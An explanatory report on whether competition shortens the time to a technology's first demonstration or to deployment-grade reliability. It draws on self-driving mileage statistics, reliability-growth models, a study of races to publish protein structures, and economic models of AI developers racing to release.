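# Whether competition speeds reliable deployment or only first demonstrations

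## What is being asked

Competition between companies can make a new technology work sooner, or make it dependable enough for ordinary people to use every day sooner. The two can be years apart. Google began testing self-driving cars in 2009, with trained operators behind the wheel who could take over. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, did not reach a million miles on public roads with nobody behind the wheel until January 2023 (*First Million Rider-Only Miles*, 2023).

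A demonstration is the first time a system does the task, under conditions its makers choose. They can pick the route, the weather and the day, and they can keep a person nearby to catch mistakes. Deployment-grade reliability is a failure rate low enough for routine use by people who cannot step in, such as passengers in a driverless car. The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use, which might be a million miles for cars, a flight hour for aircraft or a billion operating hours for chips. Exposure is the amount of real or realistic use in which failures can appear.

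Much of the work after a demonstration goes into the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together cause most of the remaining failures. Suppose a self-driving car mishandles a thousand situations, each of which comes up once in 100 million miles. The car will fail about once every 100,000 miles, but fixing one of those situations removes only a thousandth of the failures.

Development has two stages, one from the start of work to the first demonstration and one from there to reliability good enough for deployment. The question is which of them competition shortens. The arrival date of a usable product depends on the total length of both. If more competitors bring the demonstration forward by five years but lengthen the second stage by two, the product still arrives three years sooner.

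"More competition" can also mean several things. More firms may enter a field, whether or not they ever sell a product, which spreads testing over many small fleets. The prize for being first, such as a patent or a large contract, may grow while the number of firms stays the same, which changes how long each firm is willing to keep testing. Or a new rival may enter a market that an established firm already serves, where it has to match a product that customers already know. So a study of patent races, for example, is weak evidence about what happens when an airline gains a second engine supplier.

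### Why proof takes so long

Even a very good product takes a long time to prove reliable, for a purely statistical reason. Suppose a system goes through *n* independent trials without failing. Its true failure rate may still be well above zero, because a mediocre system sometimes has a lucky run. If the chance of failure in each trial is *p*, a clean run of *n* trials has probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which so clean a run would happen only 5% of the time:

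(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Medical statisticians use this formula to plan small trials, as in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. For large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 100 trials without a failure, the exact bound is 2.95% and this shortcut gives 3%. Drug-safety specialists call the shortcut the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how they apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial. If none of 3,000 patients suffered liver failure, the true risk could still be as high as one in 1,000.

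Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads per 100 million miles driven. Treating each mile as a trial and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive that far without a death before its makers could claim, with 95% confidence, that it kills people no more often than human drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance.

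The mileage needed to prove a match with human driving also rises as human driving gets safer. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the American road safety agency NHTSA, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which gives a requirement of about 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which raises the requirement to about 303 million.

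All these figures are minimums, since they assume no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars do sometimes kill people, it would take 8.8 billion miles to estimate their death rate to within 20%. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, or 11 billion for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), published by the engineering society SAE, objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection has limited force here, because about 43 deaths would be expected over 5 billion miles, and Kalra and Paddock use the approximation only above 30. The figure of 275 million miles does not depend on the approximation.

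Less severe crashes are far more common, so they yield an answer sooner. The same zero-failure calculation gives 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Even Waymo, the leader, whose cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, considers that distance too short for a separate comparison of deaths. The calculation also assumes an unchanging system, but companies keep updating their software. Waymo mostly pools the miles of successive releases because separating them would leave too little data on each.

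### What each industry asks for

Aviation has the strictest numerical requirement. The FAA, which certifies American aircraft, defines a catastrophic failure condition in its guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) as one that would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The average probability of such a condition must be on the order of 10^-9 (one in a billion) per flight hour or lower, and no single failure may cause it. This limit comes from a rough calculation by British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of one per ten million flight hours. They then assumed no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them.

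To prove such a rate by flying, a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without the failure. Manufacturers rely mainly on analysis instead. They work out which combinations of failures could bring the aircraft down, calculate how often those would coincide, and run tests where the effects need confirming. This works because engineers understand how the parts behave. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, argue that critical systems need different methods from everyday ones, and that applying everyday methods more rigorously is not enough. They add that engineers have little detailed understanding of how machine-learned components work and so must test them from outside, which gives very low confidence. If they are right, exposure matters more as evidence for a self-driving car than for an airliner's flight controls.

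Chip makers count failures per billion device-hours. That unit is as small as aviation's, but chips are cheap enough to run in large numbers at once. A maker could show a rate of one failure per billion hours by running 100,000 chips for nearly three and a half years without a failure. Makers shorten the wait by ageing chips with heat and high voltage.

For medicines the threshold is a standard of evidence, with no failure rate attached. American law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) historically expected two well-controlled trials. Prasad and Makary, then senior officials at the agency, give the statistical case for two trials in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026). An inert substance passes one trial 250 times in 10,000 but passes two only 6 times. They nevertheless made one trial plus supporting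 evidence the default, arguing that modern biology provides much of the reassurance that the second trial used to give. The FDA issued a revised draft of its guidance in June 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026). Neither version settles the question of rare side effects, where the rule of three still applies.

Operators of robotaxis, or driverless taxis, compare their safety with that of human drivers. Waymo's benchmark is the police-reported crash rate of human drivers in the areas where it operates, adjusted for under-reporting, which comes to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles across its cities. Waymo uses this benchmark to assess past driving, and decides whether new software is ready for the road through its own safety procedure.

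Critics from aviation think matching human drivers is too low a standard for autonomous cars. According to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an opinion column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, cars that only matched human drivers would kill about 36,500 Americans a year. The column puts human driving at 5 × 10^-7 deaths per vehicle-hour, 500 times aviation's figure of one in a billion. That ratio overstates the gap, because the aviation figure covers only one of an assumed hundred failure conditions. The ratio is about five when human driving is compared with the original limit for all the conditions together, one in ten million.

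### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that competition speeds only demonstrations runs as follows.

1. A demonstration needs one success, so more firms trying will bring it sooner.
2. Reliability needs accumulated exposure, and rivals split the exposure between them.
3. Firms that fear pre-emption, which is being beaten to the prize by a rival who releases, publishes or files first, cut their testing short.
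4. Buyers cannot see reliability in time to reward the firm that has it.

Premise 1 is the least controversial, but it holds only if the attempts differ, because ten firms copying the same design make fewer than ten independent attempts.

Premise 2 follows partly from the rule of three. If ten firms have each driven 27.5 million miles without a death, each can rule out only a death rate above about 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. A single firm that had driven all 275 million miles without a death could have claimed parity with human drivers. Exposure also brings reliability growth, the fall in the failure rate as engineers find and fix faults, but a fault found at one firm helps the others improve only if they hear about it. Premise 2 may fail if rivals share what they learn from failures, or if competition attracts so much money that each firm, on average, drives far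 more miles than it would have in a less competitive field. Both are plausible, so premise 2 has to be checked industry by industry.

Plenty of material suggests that premise 3 is true. The column in Communications of the ACM describes a "headlong rush to be the first to market" with self-driving cars, which Ford and Volkswagen had promised by 2021 and Toyota within a year of February 2019. Those promises are good evidence that firms felt pressure about dates, but poor evidence that anyone tested less, since a firm can also miss its date and keep testing.

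The argument depends most on premise 4. If buyers can tell which products are reliable, competition gives every firm a reason to pay for reliability, and the argument is much weaker even if premises 2 and 3 are true. In driving, outsiders have had trouble telling. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, note that public crash reports on automated cars omit the number of miles driven, and nobody can compute a failure rate from crashes alone. Waymo publishes its own mileage, but a passenger choosing between two services needs the figure from both. Even with both figures, the rule of three limits the comparison, because two young fleets with very different death rates may both have had no deaths. An airline or a computer maker that buys thousands of parts and logs every breakdown can judge reliability much more easily.

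### What would count as an answer

A useful history has to include the date of the first demonstration, the failure rate in the years that followed, the date when the product met its industry's reliability threshold, and the number of firms competing throughout. It also needs a comparison, such as a similar technology with fewer rivals. The argument that competition speeds only first demonstrations gains support if crowded fields reach demonstrations earlier but their failure rates fall no faster than elsewhere. The evidence counts against it if failure rates fall faster where more firms compete and the improvement came from something rivals did, such as winning customers with a better record.

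Even with all of these numbers, three obstacles make it hard to credit entrants with the result. One is that when a technology is about to become dependable, investors notice and new firms enter, so a historian who finds many competitors alongside rapid improvement may get cause and effect backwards. The best evidence comes from cases where the number of rivals changed for an outside reason, such as a government insisting on a second supplier.

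Funding and methods also improve over time. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock attribute much of the decline to better vehicle design. A firm that enters late has better materials, instruments and computers however many rivals it has, so comparing a crowded field today with a sparse one fifty years ago confuses the effects of competition with those of time.

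Finally, reliability records come mostly from firms that survive. A firm that gives up before selling anything has no failure rate to study, and one that closes after a bad accident leaves only a short record. The remaining firms therefore look more reliable than the typical entrant was. Some of that difference may be a real effect of competition, if customers abandoned the unreliable firms, but the data omit both companies that failed because their products were dangerous and companies that ran out of money.

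## First success and accumulated experience

Premise 1 is that a demonstration will come sooner if more firms try, and premise 2 is that reliability needs exposure, which rivals split between them. Both rest on arithmetic, which shows how much time competitors could save on the demonstration, how much they could lose afterwards, and what determines whether the saving or the loss is larger.

### The race to a first success

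Suppose each team has a constant chance per year, *h*, of making the technology work for the first time. A team then needs 1/*h* years on average, so a rate of one in twelve per year means an average of 12 years. If *n* teams work independently, their chances add up, and the average wait for whichever team succeeds first is

time to first success = 1/(*n* × *h*)

Four teams that would each need 12 years on average therefore get a first success in 3 years on average. Each extra team helps less than the one before. The second shortens the average wait by six years, and the fifth shortens it by about seven months.

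Economists use this formula to study patent races. In the model in Loury (1979), *Market Structure and Innovation*, firms choose how much to spend, and spending more raises a firm's chance of success each year. Each firm spends less when it has more rivals, but the first success still comes earlier. For example, if four teams each cut spending so much that their individual average time to success rose from 12 years to 16, the first success would still come after 4 years on average.

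The formula assumes that the teams' chances are independent. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) call this assumption "unsatisfactory" in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*. They argue that rivals choose projects that are too much alike when the winner takes nearly all the reward. A team that tries an unusual route pays all of the extra cost, but its rivals get part of the benefit because they are less likely to have to share the prize with it. In the extreme case, four teams copying one design succeed or fail together and need 12 years, the same as one team.

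The same obstacle can also hold up every team. If 6 of the 12 years are spent waiting for something no team controls, such as a fast enough chip, competition can shorten only the other 6. With four teams, the first success then takes 7.5 years on average. A published technique may raise every team's chance of success each year while making it more likely that they all fail on the same problem.

The assumption of a constant chance of success per year is doubtful too, since it implies that a team in its tenth year is no closer to success than a beginner. If the work instead has four successive stages averaging 3 years each, one team still needs 12 years on average. The first of four independent teams to succeed now takes about 6.5 years on average, because it has to be quick at several stages.

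When only one route can work and nobody knows which, teams on different routes are less likely to fail together than the formula assumes. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), a RAND study of US Air Force development, found the case for parallel projects clearest when the technical advance is large, the best route is uncertain and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Demonstrations often meet those conditions, but reliability work is less likely to, because the expensive part is the long period of use after the prototype works.

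### How failure rates fall with use

The standard description of reliability growth comes from J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric. Hill, in *Do a Duane*, a Royal Navy engineer's account of the method, dates the idea to 1962. Duane (1964), in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, reported that several quite different mechanical and electromechanical systems became more reliable at remarkably similar rates during development. When he plotted total failures against total test time, with both on logarithmic scales, the points lay roughly on a straight line, according to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015). A straight line on such scales means that the failure rate falls as a power of exposure:

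λ(*T*) = λ₁ × (*T*/*T*₁)^(−*a*)

Here *T* is the total exposure so far, λ₁ is the failure rate engineers measured when exposure was *T*₁, and *a* is the growth exponent. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling the exposure cuts the failure rate by 29%. Cutting the rate to a tenth takes a hundred times the exposure.

Engineers test a system, trace each failure to its cause, fix it and test again. Progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to turn up first, so early repairs prevent more failures than later ones.

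Chipmakers saw their products improve in a similar way. *Manufacturing* (1983), a chapter in a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), charts the improving reliability of the Motorola 6800, a microprocessor in production since 1974. The chart's title attributes the improvement to cumulative production experience, but its horizontal axis shows calendar years from 1974 to 1979, not the number of chips made. Readers therefore cannot use it to calculate a growth exponent or to separate the effect of experience from that of better equipment introduced in the same years.

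Cutting the failure rate tenfold takes 100 times the exposure if the exponent is 0.5, about 316 times if it is 0.4 and 10,000 times if it is 0.25. *Models Commonly Used to Measure Reliability Growth*, a guide from the reliability engineering firm Quanterion, puts the exponent between 0.25 and 0.4 for most projects, calls anything above 0.5 rare and gives 0.6 as the upper limit. According to ReliaWiki's *Duane Model*, no underlying theory lets engineers predict the exponent before they have data.

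In *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025), Perrone, who heads a self-driving company, calculates that reaching a very low death rate would take 4 trillion miles with a power-law exponent of 0.5 and about 10^21 miles with 0.3. Neither figure is a usable forecast, because he extends the curve from the first mile, and the National Research Council warns that the power law does not match physical reality near zero exposure.

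Researchers have begun applying these methods to systems that learn from data. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 disengagements, occasions when a test car left autonomous mode, on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% a month at Pony AI, while Waymo and Zoox showed no measurable trend. Waymo had the lowest rate and the most miles, about 2.7 million. Its lack of a trend may reflect the Duane pattern, in which a firm with long experience needs many more miles to make the same proportional gain. The analysis cannot test this because it measured change per month and did not estimate a growth exponent.

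Disengagements are also a poor proxy for failures because they miss any hazard the human driver did not react to. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) adds that better software probably makes drivers worse at stepping in, partly by changing how much they trust the car. It fitted growth models to Waymo's public data and showed how to improve their forecasts by correcting for past errors. For AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, Pan and colleagues find that no public field record pairs failures with the amount of use, so nobody can yet fit a growth curve to their failures.

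### Splitting the miles

Suppose a self-driving system fails once per 100,000 miles after its first million miles, and its growth exponent is 0.5, meaning that miles between failures increase with the square root of total miles driven. To reach one failure per million miles, a tenfold improvement, it would need to drive 100 million miles in total, a hundred times as many as it has driven so far. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take only 3 million more miles without a failure.

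Suppose the whole industry can drive 20 million miles a year. A single firm doing all the driving reaches 100 million miles in 5 years. Four equal firms drive 5 million miles a year each, and if they share nothing, each needs 20 years.

If each firm learns half as much from a rival's mile as from its own, it gains the equivalent of 7.5 million miles a year from its three rivals' 15 million. Added to its own 5 million, that makes 12.5 million a year, and it reaches the target in 8 years. With *n* equal firms that learn a share *s* from one another's miles, the time is

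years needed = (miles required / industry miles per year) × *n* / (1 + *s*(*n* − 1))

| What a rival's mile is worth compared with a firm's own | Years for four firms at 20 million miles a year in total | Total miles a year needed to finish in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 80 million |
| One third | 10 | 40 million |
| Half | 8 | 32 million |
| The same | 5 | 20 million |

When firms don't share their experience, entry therefore delays the leader only if it reduces the leader's own miles, for instance because entrants compete for the same passengers or test drivers. If four equal firms quadruple the total to 80 million miles a year, each drives 20 million and finishes in 5 years. The total must quadruple to avoid a delay only because the firms are equal. A leader that keeps its 20 million miles a year still finishes in 5 years, however little the entrants drive.

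Splitting the miles also means more failures. On this curve, a system fails about 20 times in its first million miles and about 200 times by 100 million. Four firms that share nothing would have about 800 failures in total before all their systems were as reliable as a lone firm's could be after 200.

The effect of competition looks milder when measured by failure rate instead of delay. After the same number of years, each of the four firms has a quarter of the lone firm's exposure, so with an exponent of 0.5 its failure rate is twice the lone firm's. Competition would make little difference in a market that accepts a slightly worse product, but a market with a strict reliability threshold has to wait four times as long.

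Whether competition speeds reliable deployment depends on the total time for both stages. A lone firm needs 12 years for the demonstration and 5 for reliability, or 17 in all. Four firms that share nothing need 3 years and 20 years, or 23. If each learns half of what its rivals learn, they need 3 and 8, or 11, which is six fewer than the lone firm. Four firms are faster than one whenever each learns more than a seventh as much from a rival's mile as from its own. Competition can therefore bring a reliable product sooner even if Premises 1 and 2 are both true.

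These totals assume that all four firms start building exposure at the same time. If the losers of the first race kept working independently, the second success would come 4 years after the first on average, and by then the leader would have driven 80 of its 100 million miles. But rivals often catch up faster once they know something can be done. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor which estimates that, by the end of 1947, perhaps twenty-five organisations could have made one just from knowing it was possible.

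### How much rivals learn from each other

Irwin and Klenow (1994) measured the share for memory chips in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*. Across seven generations of chips from 1974 to 1992, costs fell by about 20% each time a firm's experience doubled. A firm learned three times as much from making one more chip as it did when a rival made one. In the example, a share of one third gives 10 years.

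That is a rough guide to reliability, because they studied costs. Much of the saving came from yield, the share of chips that work when they leave the production line, whereas reliability is how long working chips last.

Using later data on other kinds of chip, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues also found substantial learning between producers in different countries (*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, 2026). They attribute it largely to deliberate acts, such as licensing technology and collaborating on research, and warn that it "cannot be taken for granted". If they are right, firms partly choose the share of their experience that reaches others, and a firm that fears its rivals may choose a low one. Outsiders can also raise the share, as aviation accident investigators do by publishing their findings.

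Nuclear power shows that dividing experience can hurt performance. Lester and McCabe (1993), in *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing*, compared reactors in the United States and France. American plants had a "sizable operating performance penalty", partly because the country had several reactor types and partly because its fragmented utility industry made sites with more than one reactor less common than in France. French plants benefited from standard designs and shared sites. Lester and McCabe measured how well plants ran, which is broader than the rate of dangerous failures, and the countries differed in other ways. Even so, the comparison supports premise 2 more directly than the chip studies do.

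### Ways around the split

Simulation could let firms test beyond the miles they can drive on roads. A company can simulate a rare situation thousands of times, and engineers can make real tests more demanding by injecting faults or choosing bad weather. They may learn more from a mile of such testing than from a mile of ordinary driving. But reliability growth is specific to the conditions of use. The National Research Council notes that laboratory tests can give a much longer estimated time between failures than later field tests do, and that a system whose makers fixed its faults in the cold may become less reliable when tested in the heat. Simulation helps most with situations that engineers already know about, and much of the long tail consists of situations they have not yet met.

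Better methods might also raise the exponent, and competing firms may find them faster. But in the example, four firms that share nothing would finish in 5 years only if the exponent rose from 0.5 to about 0.72, which is above Quanterion's upper limit. At 0.6, each would still need about 9 years. A lone firm could adopt better methods too, so they count in favour of competition only if competition produced them.

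Rivals also find different faults. Four fleets with different sensors in different cities will encounter situations that one fleet would not, so their combined miles are more useful than the same number of near-identical miles. But a fault in one firm's radar software may be irrelevant to a firm that uses cameras, so the differences that bring the first success sooner also make it harder for teams to use what the others learn.

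The most promising objection is that competition raises spending, so that entrants add test miles instead of dividing a fixed number. Economic models support part of this. In Hashmi and Van Biesebroeck's model, when a new firm enters, each established firm innovates less but total innovation rises in most market structures, much as in Loury's patent races. If road testing followed the same pattern, total miles would grow with entry, but more slowly than the number of firms.

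That would be too little for four firms that share none of what they learn, because each would have to drive as much as the lone firm. It could be enough if each firm learned a third of what its rivals learn, because each would then need to drive only half as much, for a total of twice the lone firm's. Both models concern spending on innovation, however, and a firm racing to launch may spend the extra money on new features while cutting the testing that finds rare faults.

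## The pressure to be first

Premise 3 is that firms cut testing short when they fear a rival will be first. Checking this requires knowing how long each competitor worked, how good its result was and how close its rivals were. Companies rarely publish any of this. The best evidence comes from structural biology, where scientists race to publish the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

### Why a rival shortens the work

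Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model a scientist who may have one rival. She first decides how much to spend on starting a project, for instance on growing a protein crystal. If that works, she chooses how long, *m*, to work on it before publishing. The quality of her result, *Q*(*m*), rises with time, but each extra month adds less. The first to publish gets more credit than the second, and neither scientist can see how far the other has got.

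When both scientists reason the same way, each should publish at the point where

*Q*′(*m*) / *Q*(*m*) = *r* + *g* × (*a* − *b*) / (2Δ × *c*)

The left side is the proportional gain in quality from working a little longer. On the right, *r* is the ordinary loss from delay, and the other term is the loss from the risk that a rival publishes in the meantime. This term grows with *g*, the chance that a rival has started the same project, and with the gap between the winner's credit *a* and the runner-up's credit *b*. It shrinks with Δ, the longest head start either scientist could have. The average credit a scientist can expect is *c*.

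Suppose a project reaches a fraction 1 − *e*^(−*m*) of its attainable quality after *m* years of work, and its value falls by 10% for each year of delay. A scientist with no rival works for 2.4 years and reaches 91% of the attainable quality. If she certainly has a rival, who may have started up to a year before or after her, and the runner-up gets half the winner's credit, she stops after 1.2 years, at 70%. If the runner-up got as much credit as the winner, she would again work for 2.4 years.

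A project's importance does not appear in the condition and matters only because scientists spend more to get into promising projects, which raises *g*. Hill and Stein therefore expect scientists to complete the most important projects fastest and with the lowest quality.

### The test on protein structures

Hill and Stein tested this on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists deposit structures they have solved. They began with 128,876 structures solved with X-rays between 1971 and 2018. They kept only the first structure of each protein, and only papers that reported a single structure, which left 20,434.

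The archive checks every structure in the same way. Hill and Stein combined three of its measures into one index of quality: how fine the detail in the X-ray data is, how well the proposed structure fits data the scientist set aside, and how many of its bond angles are physically unlikely. They measured time spent as the time from the X-ray experiment to the deposit, which leaves out the months scientists spend growing crystals. They counted a race when one team's structure came out after a rival had deposited its own version. To measure how promising a protein was, they predicted its citations from facts scientists knew beforehand, such as the species it came from and the number of earlier papers about it.

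They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of promise with those at the 10th. The more promising proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, up from about 6%. Scientists finished their structures about two and a half months (11%) sooner, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Part of that drop could come from less careful scientists choosing more promising proteins. But when Hill and Stein compared structures from the same senior researcher, quality was still about half a standard deviation lower for the more promising proteins, although the difference in time was no longer statistically significant.

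Promising proteins might also be harder to solve. Adjusting for their size, which predicts difficulty well, reduced the effect on quality by only about a tenth. As a stronger check, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to solve a wide variety of proteins. These teams care less about being first, and only 19% of their structures appear in a published paper, against 83% for other laboratories. If promising proteins are harder, both kinds of team should do worse on them, and any extra loss of quality in the other laboratories should come from competition.

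The structural-genomics groups spent slightly longer on promising proteins, while the ordinary laboratories spent less time on them. By this comparison, competition made the ordinary laboratories finish their work on promising proteins more than four months sooner and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

The comparison removes the effect of difficulty only if difficulty affects both kinds of team equally. That is uncertain because the structural-genomics groups had larger teams and mostly worked on smaller, less studied proteins. Their structures of more promising proteins were also lower in quality, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The figure of 0.4 is too low if this happened because these groups also cared a little about priority, but about right if promising proteins are harder in ways that size does not capture. Hill and Stein treat 0.4 as a cautious estimate.

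The most direct test is less convincing. Structures in a recorded race took about five months less, but their quality was almost the same as that of others. Hill and Stein attribute this to their measure of races, which captures rivalry only when two teams finish close together. They then used the fact that human proteins attract more races than those of other species, and found a clear loss of quality. Taken literally, though, that estimate means a race that is certain to happen lowers quality by seven standard deviations. Either recorded races reflect a small part of the rivalry scientists feel, or human proteins differ in quality for some other reason.

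Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly assigned the level of competition. Those told that a rival was almost certainly working on it expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that they were almost certainly alone. The group with a rival planned only 3.4% fewer quality checks overall, with larger cuts of 5 to 10% to repeats of the main experiment and extra experiments. Scientists may save most of the time by working harder, or they may not like to admit skipping checks. Among 8,237 researchers in a range of sciences, competition shortened the planned time in every field and reduced the planned checks in nearly all of them.

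Taken together, this is good evidence that fear of being beaten to a result makes people stop work sooner, and fairly good evidence that the work is worse as a result.

### What the haste cost

Later teams solved the same proteins again and closed about three-quarters of the gap in quality between the rushed structures and what Hill and Stein estimate the structural-genomics groups would have achieved. On average, the best version of a structure came out 4.1 years after the first, whereas competition had brought the first version forward by a few months. Some of the 4.1 years would have passed anyway, since equipment improved over the period.

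The repairs were expensive because a better structure usually needs a new crystal and a new experiment. Hill and Stein counted 18,963 to 54,816 repeated structures since 1971, depending on what counts as a repeat, and multiplied that by a cost of $80,000 to $160,000 each. The total is $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion, or $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion at their preferred cost of $120,000. They consider the estimate conservative because it omits the harm done by the delay, such as slower drug development. But the top of the range includes repeats that did not improve the quality, many of which scientists may have done for other reasons.

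Whether the same waste occurs in industry depends on how easily a firm can improve a product after release. A self-driving company can send new software to cars already on the road, so it may not have to start again after a rushed release, though it cannot undo any crashes the release caused.

In Hill and Stein's model, rivals are useful at the start of a project, because two teams are more likely than one to get it going. After that, quality depends only on time, and a second team only adds pressure to hurry. They propose ending the race once one team has started successfully. Structural biologists used to do something similar. A team that announced it had crystals could usually expect others to leave the protein alone, until the field grew too crowded to enforce the custom. The proposal fits the argument that competition speeds only demonstrations, but it assumes that one team can do all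 the remaining work, even though rivals may find different faults.

### When to release an AI system

Scientists who hurry lose some credit for poor work, but they do not pay for accidents. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes the cost of accidents in a model of two AI developers. Each developer decides whether to release its system now or test it privately for one period before releasing it. A safe system earns a profit. If a system is unsafe, it harms the public and its developer must make liability payments, after which the developer can withdraw it. Private testing catches some unsafe systems and never wrongly flags a safe one. The two systems may share faults because the developers build them in similar ways. If both systems are safe, a developer that released first keeps more than half the market after its rival releases.

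Suppose two firms can test their systems perfectly in private, so they learn nothing extra by releasing early. The systems are alike, so both are safe or both are unsafe, and the chance that they are unsafe is 55%. In each period, a firm with the market to itself earns 1 if its system is safe and loses 1 if it is unsafe. A firm that releases first keeps 80% of the market. If both firms wait, each can expect to earn 0.225. If only one waits, it can expect 0.09 and its rival 0.26. Each firm does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release and can expect only 0.175 each.

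Early release is the only stable outcome here because the gain from getting ahead exceeds the expected loss from releasing untested. The expected loss is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. The gain is 0.135, the 0.45 chance that both systems are safe times the extra market share of 0.3. If the gain is between half the loss and the full loss, both firms may wait or both may release. A firm that releases alongside its rival bears only half the loss, so it may release if its rival does, even if it would not have released first. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. If the gain is less than half the loss, both firms wait.

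Similar designs make a race more likely, because the lead matters only if both products survive. If the two systems' faults were independent, the gain in the example would fall to about 0.06, and both firms might wait. If the first firm also kept only 70% of the market, the gain would be about 0.04, and both firms would certainly wait.

Firms can also wait too long. When private tests are weak and the systems are alike, a firm can best learn whether its own system is safe by letting its rival release first. Suppose the chance of being unsafe is 60%, private tests catch three-quarters of unsafe systems, and the first firm keeps 60% of the market. A firm that releases alone can expect to earn 0.04, while its waiting rival can expect 0.16. If both wait, they can expect about 0.07 each, so neither goes first, although they would earn more in total if one did.

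Whether firms release too early or hold back too much depends mainly on the risk that a system is unsafe and the size of the first-mover advantage. When an unsafe system costs as much as a safe one earns, and the first of two firms to release keeps 80% of the market, a race can occur if the chance of being unsafe is between 50% and about 62%. Between 62% and about 73%, the firms may hold back too much. At higher risks neither releases early, which is also the best choice for the two firms together.

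These results concern release dates. The firms in the model cannot spend more on making their systems safer, and an unsafe system always becomes apparent within one period. Rare failures take far longer to appear, as the rule of three implies. A rival's first year without failures would be weak evidence of reliability, so firms would have less reason to wait and learn from it. A firm could also keep its lead for years before anyone could tell that its product was unreliable.

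### The same resources, more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, each puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

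The fixed pool resembles the industry's fixed 20 million test miles in the earlier example, where entrants could compensate by bringing in more money. In this model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race. It also makes the race safer when there are few firms, but more dangerous once the number of firms passes a critical level.

Above that number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. According to the University of Chicago Harris School (2026), where two of the three economists work, they do so because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. By the same reasoning, a firm that can credibly commit to going slowly may persuade its rivals to slow down too. Ordinary unreliability is different because much of the cost falls on the firm responsible. A company that stays out of robotaxis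 does not pay for a competitor's crashes, so it has less reason to join a race it expects to lose money on.

Models of this kind go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), in which each team gives up some of its capability for safety. The team with the highest remaining performance wins, and disaster is more likely the less safety it chose. The most surprising result was that teams may take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found that this holds only when a small lead is enough to decide the race. If luck also plays a large part, knowing rivals' capabilities is often safer, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. Only those that learn they are close have a strong reason to cut back on safety.

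### Firms with a reputation to lose

Many economists would expect competition to have the opposite effect. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why firms keep promises about quality that no court will enforce. Their answer was that customers pay more than the product costs to make, and a firm that cheats them loses that extra income once they find out. In a simple version, a firm stays honest if

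price − cost of a good product ≥ (saving from cheating) × ((1 + *r*)^*T* − 1)

where *r* is the yearly interest rate and *T* is the number of years customers take to notice. If skipping tests saves $100 per unit and the interest rate is 10%, a margin of $10 is enough when customers notice after a year. If they take ten years, the margin has to be about $159. Rare failures take a long time to notice, so reputation protects reliability least in the long tail.

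Later economists disagreed about how more rivals affect this incentive. In Hörner (2002), *Reputation and Competition*, rivals help because disappointed customers can switch to another firm, so good firms work hard to keep them. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, argues that firms fighting for market share may cut prices until their margins are too small to be worth protecting. Competition therefore supports quality only if firms still earn enough profit to make keeping their customers worthwhile.

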